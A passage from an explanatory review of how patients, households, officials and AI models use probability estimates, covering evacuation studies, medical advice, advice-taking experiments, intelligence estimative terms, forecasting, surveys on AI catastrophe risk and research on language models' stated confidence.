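| Seeing businesses close | 2 (1,069) | 0.20 | Not studied |
| Living in a risk area | 18 (12,883) | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Storm intensity | 8 (13,372) | 0.07 | 0.31 |

If half of all households received a warning and half of all households left, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that 68% of the warned households and 32% of the others left. For a correlation of 0.07, the figures would be about 54% and 46%.

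People who imagined a hurricane gave more weight to the storm's intensity than to official warnings, and people who faced one did the opposite. This may not mean that people overestimate how much they would reason from the hazard itself, because only two studies of imaginary hurricanes looked at intensity. Everyone in the path of a real hurricane also faces much the same storm, so intensity may not vary enough within a study to explain who leaves. In the survey in *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions*, which is also about an imaginary storm, the strongest predictors of intending to leave were the belief that leaving would reduce harm and the expectation of getting hurt by staying.

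Officials warn the places in most danger, so warned households have more reason to leave even if they ignore the warning. Huang tried to separate the effect of the warning from that of the danger, using surveys of people who had been through hurricanes Katrina and Rita. Warnings still had a direct effect on leaving after he took account of the damage that households expected. He suggests that some people respond to an official warning without working through what the storm would do to them. However, the abstract of a later meta-analysis of 36 studies, *Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021), lists mobile homes, perceived risk, female sex and Hispanic ethnicity as factors associated with leaving, and does not mention official warnings.

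In *Factors Affecting Hurricane Evacuation Intentions*, Lazo, Bostrom and colleagues (2015) asked 804 adults around Miami and Houston how likely they would be to evacuate, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The average answer was 3.09 if they saw a forecast that a hurricane would hit where they lived, and 4.13 if they received an evacuation order.

The survey measured intentions rather than actions, and the same people rated both situations, which may have prompted them to give different answers. People may also have assumed that the danger was closer or more certain with an order than with a forecast. The forecast in the question didn't include a probability, so the survey doesn't show how people would weigh an order against a number.

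An evacuation order can also tell people that a danger applies to them, which a forecast for the whole coast would not. In Lazo and colleagues' sample, 42% thought they lived in an evacuation zone, but only 22% did. Among those who did live in one, almost one in five thought they didn't or weren't sure.

Many people would disobey an evacuation order. Dattaro's *Facing Down a Hurricane* reports a survey in coastal Connecticut in which only 58% said they were likely to leave after an official notice. Among the Floridians in Lazo and colleagues' survey, people who valued individual autonomy more were less likely to say they would obey an order, but no less likely to say they would act on a forecast.

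### What a recommendation adds to a probability

Someone who hears a probability still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. An adviser who makes a recommendation has already decided that, using their own threshold. When an official says "You should leave", they mean that they judge the danger high enough to justify the trouble of leaving. The listener doesn't learn how high the danger is or how close the decision was.

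A good adviser may also know things about the case that a calculator leaves out. One older man in Scherr and colleagues' study had a low-risk cancer by the usual measures, which would normally be a reason to avoid active treatment. His urologist recommended it because an unusually high share of his biopsy samples contained cancer. Because this advice drew on the man's own biopsy and not just his risk group, it partly addresses the doubt about whether a risk estimate applies to the person who receives it.

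Advisers can also take some of the blame. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) cites a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer whose title names three aspects of taking advice: "Accepting help, improving judgment, and sharing responsibility". A man who chooses surveillance based on a table of percentages can blame only himself if the cancer spreads. If he followed his urologist's advice, he can go back to the urologist, who has a professional reputation to protect.

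Following advice is also less work, which matters to people who are frightened or short of time. In her dissertation, *Empowering Patients as Decision Makers*, Scherr (2017) found that patients or their companions asked for a recommendation in about 20% of the recorded appointments, sometimes by asking "What would you do?" The patients who asked tended to be more anxious about their cancer.

But few patients want to hand over the decision entirely. Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues (2020), in *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded*, asked 7,169 patients what role they preferred. About 62% wanted to decide together with the doctor, 32% wanted an active role and 5% a passive one. The men whose treatment so closely matched their urologist's recommendation may have thought they were sharing the decision.

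### When deference is reasonable

Deference means adopting another person's judgement instead of weighing the evidence oneself. Whether deferring helps depends on the probability of harm and the person's threshold for acting on it. Although the adviser usually knows more about the probability, the person knows more about their own threshold.

Suppose a treatment fully prevents a harm. The patient rates the harm at 100 and the treatment's side effects at 25, so he would want treatment only if the risk were above 25%. His doctor considers the side effects a minor nuisance, rates them at 10, and recommends treatment whenever the risk is above 10%. If the risk is 5% or 40%, doctor and patient would make the same choice. If it is 18%, the doctor recommends treatment, and a patient who defers accepts side effects he rates at 25 to avoid an average harm of 18, which leaves him 7 worse off.

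But the patient may be badly wrong about the risk. If he thinks it is 3% and it is really 60%, refusing treatment leaves him 35 worse off on average. Deferring to an adviser makes sense for someone whose own estimate of the risk could be far off and whose adviser has similar values, or has at least asked about them. It makes little sense when the probability is well known and the choice depends on taste.

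The urologists judged the medical facts well. Their recommendations followed age and Gleason score, and Scherr and colleagues cite research showing that both strongly predict whether the cancer comes back. A patient would struggle to make the same judgment from a booklet.

They did much less to find out what the men valued, though those values could easily have changed the right answer. Fagerlin and colleagues cite a decision analysis for 65-year-old men in average health, in which surgery added 0.3 years of life but also 1.6 years of impotence or incontinence. That is about ten weeks of life gained for each extra year of side effects. On these figures, a man should decline surgery if he would give up more than ten weeks of life to avoid a year of those side effects, and accept it if he would give up less. Reasonable men will differ about this, and a urologist can't learn a man's preference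 from a biopsy.

The urologists' advice was partly defensible. American cancer guidelines issued in 2012 did not list surveillance as an option for men with a Gleason score of 7 and a life expectancy of more than ten years. One trial had found that surgery cut deaths by 11 percentage points compared with watchful waiting, with the largest benefit in younger men with intermediate-risk cancers. Another trial, mostly of men whose cancers were found by screening, found no survival benefit. A younger man with a score of 7 who deferred to his urologist was probably not making a mistake. The case for deference is weaker for men with a score of 6, because urologists recommended active treatment to about three-quarters of the younger men even though surveillance was an accepted option.

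Advice that depends on which adviser a person happens to see is also a warning sign. Scherr and colleagues cite evidence that rates of surveillance vary dramatically between doctors. *Patient Preferences for Treatment of Intermediate-Risk Prostate Cancer* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the clinician's specialty, radiation or surgery, shapes treatment more than the patient's stated preference does. A tumour is the same whoever examines it, so some of this variation must come from the doctors' own values, habits or training. Asking "What would you do?" doesn't solve this problem, because doctors have been shown to recommend different treatments from those they would choose for themselves, and their values may differ from the patient's.

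Deferring to an evacuation order is usually easier to justify because households have little time, officials have better information about the storm, and nearly everyone cares far more about surviving than about avoiding a few nights away from home. Officials don't know who has a disabled parent or an unusually strong house, but for most people such details would change the decision only if the danger were very small.

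Following the neighbours is riskier, because their decisions may not be independent. If nine families leave because they saw a tenth family leave, ten empty houses reflect only one family's judgement. But neighbours face the same storm, and they have some reason to be careful because they suffer the consequences of their own mistakes.

### The judge-adviser experiment

Psychologists use the judge-adviser method to measure in the laboratory how much advice changes someone's mind, which is hard to tell from treatment records or evacuation surveys. A participant, the "judge", estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, then gives a revised estimate. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025) lists typical questions, such as the calories in a food, the date of a historical event or the distance between two cities.

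The weight of advice is the distance the judge moved, divided by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a meal has 400 calories, hears an adviser say 600, and settles on 474. They have moved 74 of the 200 calories toward the adviser's estimate, so the weight on the advice is 0.37. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

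*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was described as poor, 37% when the description gave no sign of quality, and 48% when the adviser was described as good. In the calorie example, these figures would give revised estimates of 464, 474 and 496. Information about the adviser's quality was the only characteristic that independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice.

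*Paying due heed to others' opinions* (Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio, 2019) compares such results with a benchmark of 50%. If judge and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of their two estimates is the best combination. Moving 37% of the way toward the adviser's estimate is nearly as good, raising the average squared error by only about 7%. Underweighting advice increases error more when the adviser is much better than the judge. If the adviser's average squared error is a quarter of the judge's, the best weight on the advice is 80%, and moving only 48% of the way makes the average squared error 64% higher than it would be at that weight. A recent study described in the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) also found that people make less use of good advice than they could.

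These experiments differ from the prostate cancer studies in ways that could explain why the patients seemed to follow their advisers almost completely. Participants in the experiments answer questions on which most adults can make a reasonable guess, and little depends on the answer. They also write down their own guess before they hear the adviser's. Few patients have a firm opinion about a biopsy, and they can't partly follow a recommendation to have an operation. The laboratory results are therefore better evidence of how far a probability will change someone's beliefs than of whether they'll follow a recommendation.

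### Human and machine advisers

Two well-known papers used similar experiments to compare advice from people with advice from algorithms, and their findings seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", which *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* (2026) summarises as people discounting an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation", which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines as being more likely to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* also notes that experts tend to be more averse to algorithms than other people are.

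The findings are compatible, because seeing an algorithm err is different from hearing about one for the first time. People may expect machines to be nearly perfect and judge them harshly when they are not. Officials seem to get more leeway. Huang found five studies of people who had evacuated from a hurricane that then missed them. The average correlation between that experience and evacuating the next time was −0.06, which was not significant. Mensour (2024), in *Factors that influence an individual's decision to evacuate before a hurricane*, reports that the published version of the analysis also found no effect of unnecessary evacuations. However, none of these studies ran the same test on both kinds of adviser, and a household may reasonably see a near miss as bad luck rather than the officials' mistake.

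Several large meta-analyses have since examined when people prefer each source. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It predicted that people would prefer AI only when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, which means the average response to AI was more positive than about 61% of responses to humans. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations, which means the average response to AI was less positive than about 69% of responses to humans.

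People preferred AI for some tasks, such as forecasting sales, according to MIT Sloan. A group of coders separate from the studies' participants judged how capable AI seemed at each task and how much the task needed a personal approach, so the result depends partly on their opinions. If the theory is right, patients might happily let a machine calculate their risk of a heart attack but still want a person to advise them on whether to take a statin.

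*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion is smaller in more realistic studies and has shrunk over time, especially in judgements of how competent AI is. It is close to zero in the most recent years, so old experiments are a poor guide to how people respond to AI today. The meta-analyses also disagree about robots. Robots drew the most negative responses in Zehnle and colleagues' data, but *AI aversion or appreciation* found stronger appreciation for robots than for intangible algorithms.

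Another meta-analysis, described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people rated human and AI advice about equally when they only had to evaluate it. When they had to decide whether to follow it, they generally preferred the human's advice. For example, they rated AI-written health plans as highly as human ones but were more willing to adopt a plan that a person recommended. The preference was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

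Surveys of whether people find an AI's risk estimate credible may therefore miss a reluctance that appears only when people have to act on it. *AI aversion or appreciation* similarly found that people show more appreciation for AI in what they say than in what they do.

Studies of chatbots also suggest that labelling advice as coming from a machine can matter apart from the quality of the advice. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* describes a 2019 study in which a sales chatbot sold as much as professional human agents, but purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine. That chatbot is several generations out of date, and given the trend that Zehnle and colleagues report, the effect may be smaller now.

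Designers can reduce aversion to algorithms somewhat. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce it and found an average effect of 0.23. In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues proposed one such approach, letting people adjust the algorithm's answer, even slightly. But more acceptance is not always better. Irlenbusch's review of economic experiments, *Human Trust in AI* (2026), concludes that people sometimes underuse helpful systems and sometimes rely too much on deficient ones, so neither aversion nor appreciation describes their behavior well. Separate experiments have tested how people respond when an AI states its own confidence.

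### When a trusted person passes on the number

People already hear many risk estimates from another person. Health Check patients, for example, usually hear the result of the QRISK2 algorithm from a nurse or doctor, but this doesn't guarantee that they'll believe it. The patient who laughed at a 1 in 10 chance of a heart attack had heard it from a member of staff. Larry, however, took his statins because his doctor told him to, without hearing any probability.

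The judge-adviser experiments suggest that a respected messenger could make some difference. Imagine a patient who thinks her risk is 3% and learns that it is 18%. She ends up at 7.8% if she moves 32% of the way, as people did with those who sounded like poor advisers, and at 10.2% if she moves 48% of the way, as they did with those who sounded like good ones. The messenger would change her decision only if her threshold for acting fell between those two figures, for example at 10%. Results about calories also may not carry over to people's beliefs about their own health.

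Medical trials haven't established why people follow trusted people over numbers, because they tend to change several things at once. VIPVIZA, for example, combined a nurse's call with pictures. A better trial would give everyone the same estimate and randomize both whether it came by letter or from the patient's own doctor and whether it came with a recommendation. The prostate cancer studies suggest that the recommendation would have the larger effect, since those men had the risks in writing and still largely did what their urologists advised.

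If that is right, a doctor who wants patients to use the probability should be careful about when to give advice, because a recommendation at the start of an appointment may end the discussion before they have done so. Scherr and colleagues think doctors can make recommendations and still share the decision, as long as they first ask what matters to the patient. The doctor could then explain which of the patient's answers led to the advice, so that a man whose urologist had misunderstood him could say so.

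## How governments and organisations act on probability forecasts

A patient deciding whether to take a statin weighs the trouble of taking tablets against their own risk of heart disease. Institutions split this kind of decision between people who may not bear the risk themselves. At the Environment Agency, which issues flood warnings in England, one duty officer forecasts river levels and another decides whether to warn the people whose houses may flood. *Front line perspectives on transitioning to probabilistic fluvial flood forecasts* (Arnal, 2020) reports interviews with pairs of these officers about how they work together.

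A forecast can change as it passes from the forecaster to the warning officer. Experienced forecasters correct the computer's output for faults they know about, while others pass it on unchanged. One warning officer said that if both officers interpret the forecast in their own way, they could end up with a figure that is too low. More cautious warning officers send alerts when heavy rain is forecast, while others wait for the river to rise. One described pressure to decide for political or reputational reasons, and to be seen to act early.

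The agency keeps a database that scores each warning by whether a flood followed, but it doesn't record the forecast at the time. Suppose an officer issues a warning at a 30% chance of flooding, when any chance above 10% would justify one. Seven times out of ten no flood comes, and the database counts the warning as a false alarm even though issuing it was a good decision.

### Blame for false alarms and missed disasters

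Officials may also expect more blame for failing to act before a disaster than for acting on a false alarm. In *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues surveyed 231 county emergency managers in the United States. Some imagined taking costly action on a flood forecast when no flood followed, and 18% of them were worried about their jobs. Others imagined doing nothing before a destructive flood, and 64% of them were worried about their jobs.

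Expected blame can change the probability at which an official acts. Suppose an evacuation costs a county 10 and would prevent a loss of 100, so it is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 10%. If the official expects 1 unit of blame for a false alarm and 19 for a missed disaster, evacuating minimises expected blame when the chance is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. At a 7% chance, the official orders an evacuation that costs the county 3 more than it saves on average. If the official expects 4 units of blame for a missed disaster, the threshold is 20%, and the official doesn't evacuate at 15%, although evacuating would be worthwhile for the county.

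Forecasters often worry that false alarms make people less willing to act the next time. Only 18% of the managers said a false alarm would make them less willing, but 48% of those asked about an unnamed manager in another county thought it would make that manager less willing. The second figure may be closer to how managers behave, because people like to describe themselves as steady under criticism.

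### What emergency managers do with a forecast

*Informational Determinants of Large-area Hurricane Evacuations* (Dormady, 2022) tested how officials use uncertain forecasts. In the study, 81 emergency managers and other public safety officials, along with 227 students, took a numeracy test, then decided whether, when and whom to evacuate as advisories about a storm came in. The storm was Hurricane Rita, which struck the Gulf coast in 2005, but the researchers didn't tell them that.

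The more numerate managers were almost twice as likely as the less numerate ones to give coastal communities extra time to evacuate, and the extra time came to 8.8 hours. They were also less likely to ignore the probabilistic parts of the forecast, such as the "cone of uncertainty" around the storm's track. Participants knowingly evacuated more people than necessary, but this excess was less than half as large among the more numerate.

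Numeracy can't be assigned at random, so the more numerate managers may also have differed in education, experience or other ways. The experiment did randomly vary how much forecast information people received. Arenschield reports in *Officials Leading Hurricane Response Need 'Risk Literacy'* that the fullest information added 16.6 to 22.8 hours to the time available for evacuation. This is better evidence that forecasts influence officials, but it comes from one simulated storm that hit the coast. If the storm had turned away, the early evacuations would have looked like mistakes.

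Managers are also sensitive to format. Wernstedt and colleagues told some of them that 1 out of every 10 homes in a community of 1,000 could be severely damaged, and others that there was "a 0.1 probability that homes could be severely damaged". On a seven-point scale of how likely they were to activate a costly emergency plan, 68% of the first group chose one of the top three points, compared with 39% of the second. The researchers treat the statements as equivalent and suspect that the zero in "0.1" makes the loss seem less possible. But some managers may have responded to a difference in meaning, because the first statement suggests that a flood will damage about 100 homes, and the second could mean a 90% chance that it will damage none.

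Many officials never receive a probability. Fleischhut, Göber and colleagues (2019), in *How do emergency managers use probabilistic weather forecasts in different weather situations*, report that weather services still mostly issue forecasts and warnings without one. Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues say one reason is the worry that lay audiences will find probabilities hard to understand. Users still allow for uncertainty without them. Sharp and Santos (2016), in *Hurricane Decision-Making*, report that emergency managers who don't get a reasonable worst case make one up by rule of thumb, for example by assuming the hurricane will be a category stronger than forecast.

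Research on weather forecasts gives little support to this worry. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022) is a "living" systematic review, designed to be updated as new studies appear. It concludes that average people can use probabilities if forecasters present them carefully, and that probabilities then generally improve decisions.

### Agreeing on a threshold in advance

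Organisations can deal with blame by deciding what to do before there is a forecast. In forecast-based financing, aid agencies, weather services and communities choose actions and the probability that triggers each one. When a forecast reaches that probability, the money is released and the work begins. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, 2015) sets out a method for choosing actions that allows for the risk of "acting in vain". The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre accepts some wasted action by design, as long as failing to act would cost more over time.

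This procedure applies the cost-loss rule with a written threshold. The German Red Cross's *Together We Stand* explains that disruptive actions such as evacuations need a high probability, while less elaborate ones can start at a lower probability. It also says that managers who follow the procedure will not be blamed if the disaster doesn't come. Any blame falls on whoever set the threshold, who can defend it with the record of many forecasts.

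Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) reports that agencies activated anticipatory action plans 146 times in 54 countries in 2025 and released almost $120 million. This is probably the clearest case of institutions routinely acting on forecasts. We can't tell from these totals how much damage the spending prevented, or how often the forecast disaster didn't happen.

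Governments also use thresholds to decide which risks to consider. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment generally includes a risk if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will occur in the next year, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). For risks such as storms and accidents, departments following the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* estimate a percentage chance over five years and convert it into a score from 1 to 5. Scores make it easier to compare very different risks, but a minister who sees only a score of 3 can't work out whether a precaution is worth its cost.

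### Sherman Kent and the words for odds

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate saying that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the man, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

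Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart to fix the meanings of phrases about probability. Their first version had 11 phrases, but they decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions, so they cut it to five. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases like "serious possibility". Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the chart, and others, whom he called the "poets", argued that it gave language a false precision. Kent conceded, though he deplored it, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully a writer conveys it.

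As with Yugoslavia, a misunderstanding arose before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff used the word "fair" in assessing the plan. Friedman (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, cites an account in which General Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures, because others had misread the word. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed what such terms meant to people and found general agreement on "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement on other terms.

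According to the CIA's later introduction to Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail". But agencies have since adopted fixed scales much like his.

| Term | Kent's chart | US agencies | UK agencies | NATO (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely or "probably not" | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% | 10–40% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% | 60–90% |
| Highest term | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95% or more | Over 90% |

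An event with an 85% probability is "likely" on NATO's scale, "very likely" on the US scale and "highly likely" on the UK scale. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* says that its terms match ordinary readers' understanding as closely as possible. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) tested scales based on how people interpret the words, and found that people understood these better than the scales American and British intelligence bodies were using at the time.

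American intelligence analysts must choose their terms for likelihood from a fixed list. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, also directs them to state how likely an event is separately from how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. Van der Bles and colleagues draw the same distinction between direct and indirect uncertainty.

### Do numbers make officials more willing to act?

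Some agencies discourage percentages. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone" using percentages to express likelihood. A 2007 intelligence estimate explained that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". If that is right, numbers could lead officials to take risks on weak evidence.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, compared verbal and numerical probabilities in a study of 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers at about the rank of colonel. The officials read about a proposed operation, such as a raid to rescue three aid workers held by ISIS. For the raid, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and that, if they were, the soldiers were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. All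 the officials then rated their support for the operation, and for waiting for more information, from 1 to 7.

Among 199 officials who read only about the raid, average support was 5.33 when probabilities were given in words and 4.52 when they were given as numbers. Support for waiting was higher with numbers, at 4.11 compared with 3.14. Another 208 officials also read about a drone strike and aid to foreign security forces. Numbers made no significant difference to their overall support, but did reduce their support for the same version of the raid. Numbers also reduced average support in a larger sample of the public. These results don't support the fear that numerical probabilities embolden people.

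Whether numbers make officials more careful is less clear, because the verbal and numerical versions may have described different odds. The researchers converted each word to a percentage near the middle of its range on a seven-step scale, so "unlikely" harm to civilians became a 35% chance. In an earlier survey they cite, people usually took "unlikely" to mean about 16%, "likely" 69% and "very likely" 85%. Someone who read the words that way would have given the rescue about a 59% chance of success, compared with 52% for someone who read the numbers, and would have seen a much lower risk to civilians. Officials who saw the numbers may therefore have been more cautious because the odds looked worse. The scale appeared on the page with the words, but readers often don't use a scale they've just seen.

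The officials did respond to the probabilities, generally supporting operations when the odds were good and opposing them when the odds were poor. Most of the health trials found a weaker response, but giving an opinion on a hypothetical raid is much easier than changing a diet.

### The case against numbers

A second experiment gives critics of numerical probabilities a better argument. Friedman and colleagues asked 208 of the officials to estimate the chances that 30 factual statements were true, such as that Russia's economy grew in 2014, and to make five forecasts. Half answered in percentages and half chose from seven phrases. Those who used percentages had an average Brier score 14% worse than those who used phrases. The gap fell to between 6% and 11% when the researchers interpreted the phrases differently, but even the smallest gap was statistically significant.

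People who used percentages did worse because they were overconfident. They gave more answers close to 0% or 100%, and those answers were too often wrong. Among officials who scored better than the median, the format made no significant difference. Training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

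Critics also object that a percentage doesn't show how weak the evidence is. Before the Iraq war, officials could have believed that Iraq was probably developing weapons and still hesitated, had they known how much that judgment depended on questionable informants. This is a good reason to state the quality of the evidence alongside the number, but not to prefer the word "likely", which doesn't show the quality of the evidence either.

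People may also keep using vague words because the vagueness protects them. An analyst who wrote that an attack was "a serious possibility" can later claim to have been right whether or not it happened. Friedman and colleagues call this "elastic redefinition". An institution that wants to learn from its mistakes has to remove that protection, and some analysts will understandably resist.

Numerical probabilities help a decision-maker see whether a disagreement matters, even when they don't resolve it. Before the bin Laden raid, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the house at 60%, while other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). If the raid was worthwhile at any probability above 30%, President Obama didn't need to settle who was right.

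### Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events such as elections and wars, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. These scores form a track record that gives others a reason to take a single forecast seriously. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability.

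*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* used forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament to test whether precise numbers add information. Rounding the forecasts to the categories that intelligence agencies use made them less accurate. Analysts who can write only "likely" may therefore be unable to convey some of what they know.

American intelligence agencies ran a classified prediction market for their staff in the 2010s, and the British government opened an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Evidence that a forecast from either changed a policy is much harder to find than evidence that the forecasters were accurate.

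One likely reason is that tournaments need questions with clear answers, and Friedman (2025) points out that the line between success and failure in national security is often subjective. Officials also need to know how much a policy would change the odds. In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal told President Obama that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success". He didn't say how good that prospect was, or how much worse it would be without the extra troops. A tournament can score only a forecast about the policy the president chooses, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

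### The probability of a catastrophe from AI

Researchers have also estimated the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One group was asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species, and their median answer was 5%. A different group was asked a narrower question, how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

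The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Perhaps mentioning loss of control made people imagine a specific scenario. Differences between the two groups may also have contributed. An official who quotes one of these figures should include the question that produced it. Nobody can check the calibration of such estimates, and people who are good at building AI systems aren't necessarily good at forecasting how those systems will affect the world.

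Even so, the figures are far above some thresholds that governments already use. When a third version of the question specified the next 100 years, the median answer was again 5%. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 50 times the level at which Britain generally considers a risk for its national assessment. That assumption is crude, but the estimate would have to be many times too high for the true risk to fall below that level. Meeting the threshold means only that a government should examine the risk. Whether to slow AI development depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the danger and what its drawbacks would be, and the survey question covers neither.

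Friedman and colleagues' experiments can't show how officials would respond to these numbers. Percentages made some officers warier of a raid, but in that case acting was the risky choice. People who want to slow AI down think the risky choice is to continue development, while their opponents think it is to delay, so the same wariness could push an official either way. To find out, researchers could give the survey's estimate to a random half of a group of officials and then ask all of them about the same policy.

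## How an AI system estimates its own risk of error or harm

Researchers can most easily check a model's estimates of whether its answers are wrong, because they can ask it thousands of questions with known answers. Estimates of whether it will fail a task take longer to check because tasks take longer to grade. Serious harms are so rare, and depend so much on the situation, that there may be no useful record to compare an estimate with.

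### Three sources of a number

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before writing each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If a question has options A to D and the model gives the letter B a probability of 80%, that figure can serve as its confidence that B is correct.

Researchers often correct these probabilities using a separate set of questions with known answers. A standard correction, temperature scaling, has a single setting that pulls all the probabilities towards an even split or away from it. With two options and a setting of 2, it takes the square root of the odds, so 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). With two options, the answers stay in the same order, so the correction can improve calibration but not discrimination.

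Word probabilities are harder to use when the answer is a sentence, because they measure how likely a particular wording is. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might have a 50% chance of writing "Canberra", a 30% chance of "It's Canberra" and a 15% chance of "The capital is Canberra". The model is then 95% likely to name Canberra, but no single wording has more than a 50% chance. If a model reasons at length before answering, it may give the letter B a probability close to 100% once its reasoning has reached B, even if it would often have reached C on other attempts. Many companies also don't let users see the word probabilities.

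A second method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten name Canberra, the model's confidence in Canberra is 70%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. Grouping prevents differences in wording from counting as disagreement, but it requires a way to determine which answers mean the same, and generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one. Agreement also measures only consistency, so a model that has learned a common mistake from its training data may repeat it in all ten answers.

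The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, which works with any model that can answer questions. This looked surprisingly good in 2023, when Tian and colleagues (cited by Duan and colleagues) found that asking models for a numerical score gave better calibration than their raw word probabilities did.

### What a model's stated confidence tracks

More recent results are less favourable to asking a model how confident it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence with corrected word probabilities in four models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. The ranges below cover the four models and two sets of questions.

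| Source of the confidence | c-statistic for telling right answers from wrong |
|---|---|
| Corrected probability of the chosen letter | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Model's rating on a ten-step scale of labels | 0.53 to 0.65 |
| Model's rating from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 |

Guessing would score 0.50, so some of the stated ratings were almost useless for picking out the wrong answers. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, which was about calibration rather than discrimination.

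One model in Kumaran's experiments, which weren't designed to measure calibration, was severely overconfident. Google's Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence at 100 for more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard academic questions. All four models tested got fewer than half of those questions right. No correction could make Gemma's ratings useful, because almost every answer would still have the same number.

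Kumaran's main question is what stated confidence measures, if it tracks correctness so poorly. In the first stage of the experiment, a model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence. It had not been told there would be a second stage. In that stage, the model was shown its answer again and chose either to commit to it, so that an imaginary user would see it, or to abstain and reply "I don't know". Kumaran could then compare how well the confidence rating predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would commit to it.

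It predicted the model's choice to answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Across eight models, four sets of questions and several ways of wording the task, its c-statistic was 0.16 higher on average for the choice than for correctness. The corrected word probabilities predicted both about equally well. The choice was only loosely related to whether the answer was correct. Models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but among the four that answered without reasoning, the difference was between 3 and 22 percentage points.

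This result could arise even if stated confidence were only an imprecise estimate of being right. If a model abstained whenever that estimate was below 60%, for example, the estimate would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from the confidence ratings everything that the word probabilities could account for. If the ratings were only rough estimates of correctness, the remainder should have been noise. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median c-statistic of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49).

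Evidence from the models' internal activity supports the same conclusion. Kumaran recorded this activity in Gemma 4 just after it had answered and before it learned that it could abstain. A simple classifier trained on the recordings predicted whether the model would abstain (c-statistic about 0.94) better than whether its answer was correct (about 0.66). Shifting the activity in a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

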